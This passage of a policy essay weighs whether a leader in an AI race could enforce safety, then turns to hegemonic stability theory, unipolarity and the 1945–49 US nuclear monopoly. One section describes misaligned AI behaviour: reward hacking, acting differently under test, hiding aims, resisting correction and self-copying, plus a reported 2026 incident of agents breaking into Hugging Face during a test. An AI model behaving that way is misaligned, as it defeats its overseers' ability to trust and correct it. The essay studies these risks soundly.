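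Countries could also use force to support a treaty. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2023 article in *TIME* in which Yudkowsky proposed a moratorium on large AI training runs and said that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Bombing a datacenter in a weak state would not require a decisive advantage, but bombing one in China or the United States would risk nuclear war.

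The most attractive way to enforce safety is to share benefits with societies that comply. But this depends on trust, because nobody could make the winner keep its word once it had a decisive advantage. The winner would have to share things like medicines and cheap energy without sharing the means to build a rival superintelligence. Its promise not to interfere in other societies would have to allow inspections.

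### How long the lead must last

Even a winner with all these instruments would need time to prepare them. Suppose the leader builds a dangerously capable AI, and its nearest rival will build one L months later if nobody interferes. The leader needs S months to make its own system safe and another E months to turn it into the power to stop the rival. Enforcement works only if L is greater than S + E.

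A six-month lead fails if making the system safe takes four months and gaining enforceable power takes nine, because the leader needs 13 months. These examples use invented figures:

| Lead | Time to make the AI safe | Time to gain enforceable power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 9 months | 11 months too short |
| 6 months | 4 months | 9 months | 7 months too short |
| 24 months | 4 months | 9 months | 11 months to spare |
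| 24 months | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months too short |

The leader could try to do both jobs at once. But gaining power alone takes nine months, so the six-month lead would still be three months too short. The leader would also be using an AI to build weapons or break into foreign computers before it knew whether the AI was safe.

Aschenbrenner recognises part of this problem. He says that a lead of two years instead of two months "could easily make all the difference", and that the leader could "cash in" part of it by doing extra safety work. He mentions a possible delay of six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. But the leader could not also use that time for enforcement. A six-month delay would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months and a one-year lead to six months.

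The time needed to gain the power to enforce safety could vary enormously. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might be enough to shut down older militaries, in which case a lead of a few months could be decisive. If the winner instead needed millions of drones and missile interceptors, it would first have to build the factories to make them. Governments would also need time to decide what to do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

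The leader's advantage may grow or shrink. According to the dominance doctrine, it grows as AI systems take over AI research, because the best systems improve fastest. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that two projects were unlikely to go through the transition to superintelligence at the same time if it took hours, days or weeks, but that several probably would if it took years or decades. The lead may disappear suddenly, however, if a rival steals the leader's model weights, the numbers that encode a trained AI. Aschenbrenner warns that a less cautious thief might then overtake the country that did the original work.

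The leader could use weaker instruments to gain time for stronger ones. In the six-month example, chip restrictions or sabotage would have to delay the rival by more than seven months. This is probably the most realistic way to meet the condition with a short lead, though it would also warn the rival that stronger action was coming.

### Would the leader control its own AI?

The argument for enforcement fails if the winner cannot control its AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely that is, but they argue that if an AI is powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it is both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to outclass all rival armies and AI systems, so the methods that had controlled its weaker predecessors might fail, and there would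 be little time to invent new ones. A race would make this worse by drawing people and computers away from safety research.

Rendall and colleagues explain how control could fail. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for good results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers also see only what a system does during training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour there but very different behaviour in the world. Tests may not reveal the difference, because the most advanced systems can often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

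An AI could achieve almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and wasn't switched off, so a misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to hide its aims and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Even without hostility towards humans, it could do enormous damage by using resources they need.

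In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a security incident report by Britain's AI Security Institute. They take these reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward.

The break-in is strong evidence that a leading developer cannot yet rely on its systems to stay within the limits it sets. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, since the agents involved were far less capable. Methods of control may improve, perhaps with help from AI, but developing them would use up part of the lead.

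Nobody knows how likely a permanent loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 per cent or more. Such an AI might not be superintelligent or succeed in taking over, so the figure does not estimate the chance of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none.

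### The case for a careful leader

Supporters of racing can accept all these dangers and still reply that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it would be better for the leader to be a careful developer, willing to use part of a long lead to work on safety, than a careless one. Careless developers do exist. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

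An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why this reply is so persuasive. In it, American leaders are about to build superintelligence and believe there is a 10 per cent chance that they will lose control of it, with human survival at stake. They also believe there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they hold back. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, they will go ahead.

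The decision depends on treating those outcomes as equally bad. Suppose American leaders considered a loss of control five times as bad as Chinese domination, and thought China was as likely to lose control as they were. If Chinese domination counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm would be 0.5 from building and 0.28 from holding back, so they would hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this position when discussing the fear that an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

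Racing could also change the probabilities. If competition raised the American risk of losing control from 10 to 25 per cent, the supposedly careful developer would pose a greater risk than the 20 per cent chance that China would build the technology at all. The careful developer is safer because it has time, which a close race takes away. Aschenbrenner himself expects that the United States would almost certainly race ahead without restraint if its lead were only two months.

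Rendall and colleagues add that a leader who could be careful without losing the lead might still choose not to be. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would regard a safety regime as an important goal, but they find that the current Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Another government might behave differently, but a plan that depends on the winner's caution can't protect the world from a careless winner.

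A careful developer can also make others safer without beating them. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has an interest in sharing ways to prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think such cooperation might succeed even if every attempt at a treaty failed. It would help less with a developer who ignored the solutions because they slowed the work.

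### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman's main claim is that the reasons to race to superintelligence are also reasons not to. A state has a reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and governments are rational and well informed enough to know this. But then its rivals also know that losing would leave them defenceless. They will keep up if they can steal the technology, and if they can't, they may attack before the project is finished.

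A state that avoided a war would still have to control its AI and guard against a coup. Whoever commanded a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage at home as well as abroad, which would make a coup much easier. The usual aim of an American project is to protect liberal democracy from China, but its success could destroy liberal democracy instead. Developing the AI quickly and in secret would increase the danger, because the public would have no say in who controlled it.

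Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only out of fear that the other is racing. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2 and the one that holds back gets 0. (The paper prints those last two payoffs the other way round, which must be a slip, because restraint would then be the better choice even against a rival that was racing.)

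If p is the probability that the other side will hold back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above one in nine. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspection could be far from perfect and still keep both sides out of a race.

The result depends heavily on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in the other. If it were worth more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. The American leaders who put their risk of losing control at 10 per cent would need to be over 90 per cent sure that China would hold back. If they also counted the dangers of war and dictatorship, and put the total risk of building at 40 per cent, they would need to be only 60 per cent sure. People who disagree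 about whether to race may therefore accept the same reasoning but differ on how bad winning would be.

Others have also argued that self-interest could be enough to prevent a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore why self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that a treaty might need little enforcement, because fear of the resulting conflict would deter cheating. That is plausible for a few great powers that can watch one another's data centres, but much less so for private groups, which might not fear a war between states and would be hard to find once the necessary hardware was cheap.

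## Have dominant powers kept order in the past?

The plan to win a race and then enforce safety requires the winner to police the world for as long as the danger lasts. No country has ever held a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world, so there is no direct historical test of this plan. But some states have been far stronger than their neighbours, and scholars have long argued about whether this made the neighbours safer or richer.

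The best-known argument that dominant powers have kept order is hegemonic stability theory. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) describes it as the view that strong international regimes develop more easily when power is concentrated in one dominant state. A regime here means a set of rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow, for instance on trade or exchange rates.

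### The missing lender

The theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, calls the economist Charles Kindleberger the theory's father because of his book *The World in Depression* (1973). Kindleberger argued that an open world economy needs one country to stabilise it in a crisis. That country buys goods that producers cannot sell elsewhere, keeps making long-term loans abroad when business is bad, and acts as lender of last resort by lending to those caught in a financial panic.

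Britain had played this part before the First World War. From 1929 to 1931, according to passages that the Independent Institute quotes from the book, Britain was no longer able to do so and the United States was unwilling. According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (1973), Britain was worried about the pound and about jobs at home, and the United States also put its domestic interests first. The United States already had the largest economy in the world, but this did not produce order because it was unwilling to use its power for other countries. In 1930, for example, Congress raised tariffs.

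Three periods in monetary history appear to fit the idea that a dominant power keeps order, but three periods are very little evidence. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* recounts that specialists have credited British dominance for the long life of the gold standard and American dominance for the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates, which lasted until 1971. They blame the turmoil between the wars on the lack of a hegemon, but that turmoil has other explanations. Milton Friedman blamed the Depression on American monetary policy. If he was right, a better central bank in one country might have prevented much of the damage without any country leading the world.

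### Who pays for order?

There is also a logical argument for the theory that doesn't depend on the 1930s. Some kinds of order are public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who pay nothing. Suppose that patrolling a sea route against pirates costs 100 a year and is worth 300 a year to the countries that use the route, with the benefit divided in proportion to their trade. A country with 40 per cent of the trade gains 120, so it will pay for the whole patrol and still be 20 better off.

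Now suppose that 100 countries each have 1 per cent of the trade. Each gains only 3 from the patrol, so none will pay the full 100. If they split the bill, each would pay 1 and be 2 ahead. But a country that refuses to pay while the other 99 keep the patrol going is 3 ahead, so each is tempted to leave the bill to the rest, and the patrol may go unfunded. A similar problem arises as a hegemon declines. Once the large country's share of the trade falls below a third, it would lose money by funding the whole patrol itself, even though the patrol is worth as much to the world as before.

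*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory, in which the large country pays and the small ones contribute nothing, from a coercive version, in which the large country makes them contribute. If it charged each of 60 small countries 1.5, they would still be better off than with the pirates, but if it charged them 4, they would be worse off and the large country would make a large profit. Both arrangements keep the sea safe, so a record of order does not by itself show that a hegemon made its subjects better off.

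According to Snidal, both versions assume that the issues at stake are public goods and that states cannot act collectively. The first assumption often fails. A hegemon can protect its allies without protecting other countries, so it can charge for protection.

The second fails if a few fairly large states can do the job together. Suppose four countries have 15 per cent of the trade each and 40 small ones share the rest. Each of the four gains 45, too little to pay for the patrol alone. But three of them could pay about 33 each and all come out ahead. If one dropped out, the other two would have to pay 50 each, more than they gain, and would give up, so each of the three has a reason to stay. The four might quarrel over which of them benefits without paying, but they don't need a hegemon. Snidal concluded that cooperation need not vanish when a hegemon declines. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in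 *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought his defence of this conclusion was unsound, but they built a different model that supported it.

Three countries could not protect the world this way from a weapon like Bostrom's easy bomb. If the fourth refused to police its citizens, the others would have to make it comply, which might require the kind of power the group was supposed to replace.

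In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane offers another way to do without a hegemon. He accepts that cooperation is very difficult to organise but argues that fragmented power need not lead to economic conflict. Institutions give governments information about one another, make cheating easier to spot and save them from negotiating every issue from scratch. Because institutions are easier to maintain than to found, rules that a hegemon helped to create may outlast its dominance.

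Governments that expect to deal with each other repeatedly can gain more by keeping an agreement than by cheating. Suppose two governments each gain 3 units a year while both keep an agreement. A government that cheats gains 5 in the first year but only 1 in each later year, because the other stops cooperating. If there is a 90 per cent chance each year that their dealings will continue, keeping the agreement brings an average total of 30, while cheating brings 14. A government gains more by cheating only if the chance of continuing is below 50 per cent.

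This works well for tariffs, where a cheated government can retaliate next year. It works much less well if a single act of cheating could bring a decisive advantage or kill a large part of humanity, because the victims may have no chance to retaliate. The historical evidence for Keohane's view is also not clear-cut. The International Monetary Fund outlived the exchange-rate system it was set up to run, but the United States remained its most powerful member, so the Fund's survival does not show that an institution can outlast its hegemon.

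### How dominance arises and decays

Robert Gilpin extended the argument from money to war and to earlier centuries. According to *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that states expand because, at least at first, they gain more than they lose. Better transport and weapons let them seize and hold land further from home. A larger state can provide security more cheaply, and when wealth came from farming, more land directly meant more power.

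A dominant state's military and economic techniques gradually spread to other states, so its lead shrinks while it still has a large domain to defend. Gilpin thought that a great war had typically settled this mismatch, after which the victor set new rules. On this account, a dominant state could preserve its order only by stopping others from learning what made it strong.

Many scholars of international relations expected dominance to be rare. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state looks likely to dominate the others, they prevent it by allying against it, building up their own forces or copying its methods. This is roughly what happened in modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

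Kaufman and colleagues argued that evidence from Europe could not show whether balance-of-power theory was true in general, since scholars had developed it to explain Europe. They therefore commissioned eight case studies of other times and places, including Assyria, Greece and Persia, ancient India, China before its unification, Rome, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) also presented the project's work as a journal article. The contributors examined both the outcome and whether states had tried to balance.

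The outcome was hegemony "over and over again". By hegemony, Kaufman and colleagues mean effective control over another state's foreign policy, a stricter test than setting the main rules. They suggest several reasons why balancing against a rising power fails. Each threatened state would like the others to do the resisting. It is often unclear which of several ambitious neighbours is the real danger, and a rising power can buy off some of its opponents while it fights the rest. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which announces a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence refutes the stronger versions of the theory.

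However, eight chosen cases cannot show how common dominance is, and some of these systems are famous because somebody conquered them. *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850* (Wilkinson 1999) avoids this problem by classifying one region every 25 years for almost three millennia, on a scale from a universal empire to many small states with no great power. It finds several long stable periods of different kinds, but no normal condition. *The Far Eastern World Political System* covers a similar span and finds that unipolarity was the most common structure, occurring in eight separate periods.

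So dominance is neither an anomaly nor the natural state of things. Kaufman and colleagues deliberately did not study whether it brings peace.

### Rome, China, Britain and the United States

At its height in the second century AD, the Roman Empire covered only about 3 per cent of the world's land, though perhaps a fifth or a quarter of all people lived there. Kaufman and colleagues note that even Rome had neighbours it did not control, from the Picts of Scotland to the powerful Parthian Empire in the east. Inside its frontiers it collected taxes, put down revolts and ended the wars that Mediterranean cities and kingdoms had fought for centuries. Its own generals then fought one another for the throne. The western half broke up in the fifth century after civil wars, invasions and the loss of its richest provinces, while the eastern half lasted another thousand years.

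In China, the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC, ending what Wilkinson describes as about five centuries of competition among many states. The first emperor imposed common laws, weights and writing. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, he also had weapons from all over the empire melted down and cast into bells and statues. Rebels still overthrew the dynasty within 15 years. The Han dynasty, which kept much of Qin's administration, ruled for about four centuries with one interruption, and its census of AD 2 counted nearly 58 million people. It had an outside rival, the nomadic Xiongnu, whom it paid for decades not to raid. The Han had collapsed by AD 220, after the generals who suppressed a great rebellion divided the country.

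Nineteenth-century Britain governed no other great power, although its empire contained nearly a quarter of the world's people by 1913. Its navy fought piracy and the slave trade and kept the sea lanes open, and Britain supplied the loans and open markets that Kindleberger admired. It could do much less on land. It fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s and stood by while Prussia defeated Denmark, Austria and France. Its lead shrank as Germany and the United States industrialised, and two world wars exhausted its finances.

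The United States had about 6 per cent of the world's population in 1950 and has about 4 per cent today. Apart from occupying Germany, Japan and a few other places, it has exercised its power over other states through alliances, money and military force. It protected western Europe and Japan, and in 1991 it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. For 40 years it could not police the half of Europe that the Soviet Union controlled.

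American dominance has not clearly ended. DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, describes hegemony as a practice that can be lost and that depends on material strength and on the consent, or at least acquiescence, of the countries being led. BasisPoint Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro* (2025) uses Kindleberger's theory to interpret Donald Trump's tariffs. Kindleberger wanted a stabiliser to keep its markets open in a crisis, so a country that closes them has given up part of that role, even if it is still the strongest.

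None of these four governed most of humanity. Three have ended, but that is weak evidence that dominance must end. Even if 30 per cent of dominant powers lasted indefinitely, there would be a 34 per cent chance that three picked at random would all end. How long they lasted matters more. Britain's primacy lasted about a century, whereas Bostrom's vulnerabilities might last as long as the knowledge of how to exploit them.

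The cases are also not independent of one another. The Han inherited a unified country from Qin, and the United States took over Britain's financial role, some of its naval bases and many of its ideas about trade. Rome and Han China are nearly independent cases, but neither had factories or nuclear weapons. Wilkinson's dataset has the same problem on a larger scale. It lists the Zhou dynasty as a hegemon in eight successive entries, from 1025 to 850 BC, but these all cover one long episode.

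A list of successful hegemons also leaves out those who tried and failed. Napoleon and Hitler both tried to dominate Europe, and their wars killed millions without producing any lasting order. Even the successful hegemons look worse if one counts the wars of conquest that came before the peace. Someone deciding whether to seek dominance has to consider the harm done in gaining it and the chance of failing.

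### War under a single great power

The years since the Cold War are the closest modern test. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, though many scholars had expected it to be brief and violent. He reasoned that the American lead was so large that no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so the usual contest for leadership would disappear. The United States would also have the means and the motive to calm quarrels among the other major powers, and everyone would know that whichever side it backed would win. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this peace was that the United States might not stay involved abroad.

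In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro agreed that war between great powers was impossible while there was only one, but argued that the great power could still go to war with weaker states. He distinguished major powers, which can deter the strongest state, from minor powers, which cannot. He counted every nuclear-armed country apart from the United States as a major power. During the Cold War, a minor power in a dispute with one superpower could often turn to the other. When there is only one superpower, it has no such protector. Most minor powers side with the dominant state, but it is likely to fight those that resist because they think siding with it would mean giving up too much.

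This can happen even if the dominant state is not aggressive. If it wants only to preserve existing borders, alliances and the balance of forces, weaker states may still doubt its intentions and arm themselves, and it may attack to stop them. If it withdraws from world affairs, wars between the other major powers become possible again.

Monteiro supported his argument by counting wars between states. A great-power year is one year for one great power, so two great powers over ten years make 20 great-power years. The last row of the table divides his number of wars by calendar years instead.

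| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–1989 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

The 59 per cent figure means that the only great power was at war for much more of the time than a typical great power in earlier periods, not that the world had more wars involving a great power. Monteiro presents the fourth row as the chance that such a war would break out in any given year, but this overlooks how many great powers there were. Per calendar year, the multipolar period had the most such wars, at about one every four years. They included both world wars, each of which counts as one war, the same as Kosovo in 1999.

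Wohlforth (2012) objected that Monteiro's 59 per cent was "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Eleven of the 13 years at war do fall between 2001 and 2011, and without them the figure would be 9 per cent. But the Cold War figure depends just as heavily on Korea and Vietnam. With so few wars, a single long one can change how the periods rank.

Wohlforth preferred to look at the whole world, and he judged the period after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. He based this on the number of wars, the number of people killed, the burden of military spending and a person's risk of dying in organised violence, and reached the same judgment on each measure. He conceded that his earlier theory was incomplete, because peace among the other major powers depended on an American choice to provide security in the most important regions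 as well as on unipolarity.

More recent evidence poses problems for both positions. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, used a dataset of American interventions from 1776 to 2019 to compare the Cold War with the years after 1990, and found that the United States intervened more often once it had no rival. This fits Monteiro's account better than Wohlforth's. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a large war between other states, and the United States was not a party to most of the interstate conflicts that SIPRI counted in 2025. If the world is still unipolar, these conflicts are evidence against the claim that unipolarity is peaceful, but people who think unipolarity has ended can attribute them to its end.

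An authority meant to suppress dangerous technology would have to coerce states that refuse to comply, so wars between the strong and the weak would be partly intended. But if only countries with nuclear weapons are safe from the dominant power, its policing also gives weaker states a reason to acquire them as a deterrent. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro concludes that American dominance could last, provided that the United States stays militarily engaged and accommodates China's economic growth, but that this strategy would lead it to fight often.

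Unipolarity cannot fully explain the lack of a third world war either. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided open war with each other for over 40 years, when the world had two great powers. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation for both periods, and trade, democracy and memories of 1945 may have helped. We cannot separate the effects of these causes by comparing the two periods, because most of the causes were present in both.

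## Has a dominant power ever controlled a dangerous technology or practice?

To protect the world from a dangerous technology, a dominant power would have to stop every other country from misusing it, which is a different task from preventing wars or keeping trade open. The closest historical test is the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The United States failed to keep its monopoly, but in later decades it did much better at limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries, with help from its main rival, the Soviet Union. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade and Tokugawa Japan's restrictions on guns are older cases of a power trying to control a dangerous practice or technology.

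### The American nuclear monopoly

The US nuclear arsenal was very small at first. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* lists 6 bombs at the end of 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) uses a later count, with only 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Even fewer were ready for use. In April 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled.

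This was far below what the armed forces wanted. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog reports that a month after Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when the country had enough material for one or two. It had fewer than 123 before 1949 by either count.

Few Americans knew any of this. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as saying that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew. So most people who argued about how to use the monopoly were guessing at how much force it represented.

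Many officials also overestimated how long the American monopoly on the bomb would last. In September 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. He also thought that the Soviet Union had too little high-grade uranium. The United States was secretly trying to monopolise the world's supply. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

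### Plans for international control

American officials considered giving up their nuclear monopoly. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had chaired a federal power agency. Expert advisers led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the committee's report, which appeared in March.

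The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that inspection alone would not work. It proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and run all mining, refining and production of the raw materials for nuclear energy, and have a monopoly on every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power plants on "denatured" fuel, which experts wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. The monopoly would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would have been a violation, whatever its purpose.

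The authority would have spread its plants among many countries so that none would have had a great advantage if the system broke down. A country that seized the plants on its soil would have alarmed the others, who could then have seized the plants on theirs. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission, as Williams (2005) recounts, that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His plan kept the outline of the Acheson-Lilienthal report but was much harsher:

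- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto on atomic matters.
- The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.
- Private companies would do much of the mining and refining, under licence or inspection.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would still apply. The United States would have had to disarm before it had any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

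In December 1946 the Baruch Plan won ten votes in the UN commission, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since no plan could work without the Soviet Union, the abstentions amounted to a veto. The commission lasted until 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, has never had powers close to those Oppenheimer's group had in mind.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each probably have been enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. One was the order of the steps, since either the United States had to give up its bombs first or the Soviet Union had to reveal its secrets first. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, before the United States decided whether to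 continue with the plan.

Inspection was another obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to assure the United States that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb project would also have revealed targets for a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme open enough to satisfy the United States without the Soviet Union considering it a threat to its existence.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much. Historians think Stalin was determined to have his own bomb after August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain of this. Many American officials saw the bomb as the main defence of western Europe, where the Soviet army was far larger. By mid-1946, both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

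The veto mattered less than Baruch supposed when he made it the centre of the dispute. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only sanction left would be war, and no voting rule could stop the other members from fighting. In any treaty against a great power, rules can make a violation clear, but enforcement still depends on whether somebody is able and willing to fight.

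Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed or clearer policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required a much larger change, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, military parity between the two countries, or leaders who feared an arms race far more. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the result.

### Bertrand Russell and preventive war

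If Stalin would not agree to international control of atomic weapons, the United States could try to use its monopoly on them to force him. Bertrand Russell, who had told the House of Lords in 1945 that the world must abolish war, became the best-known advocate of this approach. He wanted the West to form an alliance that would grow into a world government, at least for armaments, and to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join.

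Scholars still dispute whether Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war whatever the Soviet Union did from calling for war only if it rejected an ultimatum. He finds no statement in which Russell advocated war unconditionally. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war for world empire. In 1947 he said publicly that if the rest of the world insisted on control of atomic energy to the point of war, it was "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way.

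Russell became more pessimistic after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still favoured the ultimatum. Perkins regards that letter as the one clear case in which Russell backed a threat he expected to fail.

Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, defends Russell by arguing that the threat of war was meant to prevent war. But when Russell was asked in a 1959 BBC interview whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996). He also said that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. Whether Russell wanted war or only the threat of it matters for judging his character, but a government that adopted his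 policy would have had to plan for war either way.

Russell's argument compares a small war soon with a huge one later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a war in 1948 would kill 5 million people and a later nuclear war 200 million, and that Stalin had a 70 per cent chance of giving in to an ultimatum. The ultimatum would then cause 1.5 million deaths on average. If it removed all danger of the later war, it would save lives overall even if the chance of that war was only 1 per cent. But if it lowered the chance only from 10 to 9.5 per cent, it would prevent 1 million deaths on average, fewer than it caused. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether a victory or an agreement signed under threat would have kept the Soviet Union disarmed for generations. To ensure that, somebody would have had to occupy or inspect an enormous, hostile country the whole time.

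Albert Einstein, who shared Russell's wish for a world government, proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join without threatening it. If it refused, the other countries would form the government without it and let it join later. This plan avoided the risk of starting a war, but it would have left out the country most likely to build the atomic bomb next.

### Why Washington did not attack

Some people on the right shared Russell's position. Zaidi and Dafoe list the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening the Soviet Union with an atomic attack on its nuclear facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan.

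The United States probably lacked the means to disarm the Soviet Union by bombing it. Its planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about where Soviet facilities were, and 13 or even 50 bombs would not have been enough against a country of that size. A strike would probably have led to a general war. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilising, and American planners expected it to occupy much of Europe for at least a year.

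There was also little will for a preventive war. The public had just been through a world war and wanted its soldiers home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles. Overconfidence also played a part, since a government that expected to keep its monopoly until 1956 had no reason to fight in 1948. Public support for preventive war didn't grow much until after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Any leader with a temporary advantage would face this problem, because the danger is easiest to ignore during the period when acting against it would be least difficult.

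### What the monopoly could compel

The American atomic monopoly may have helped to deter a Soviet attack on western Europe, but nobody can check this, because Stalin may never have intended one. It did little to make the Soviet Union change its behaviour. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, took up the idea of international control in late 1945 partly because he had found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. The monopoly did not loosen Stalin's hold on Poland or Romania, prevent the coup in Czechoslovakia or stop the blockade of West Berlin, which began in June 1948. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal kept the city supplied. In the year and a half before the blockade, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, American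 nuclear diplomacy focused more on Britain than on the Soviet Union.

The American nuclear monopoly also failed to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. The monopoly ended after four years, when the American arsenal was only starting to become large. This is strong evidence that being first with a terrible weapon does not by itself bring a decisive strategic advantage. It is weaker evidence about a leader with thousands of such weapons, good intelligence and the will to use them, because the United States had none of these.

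### Non-proliferation after 1949

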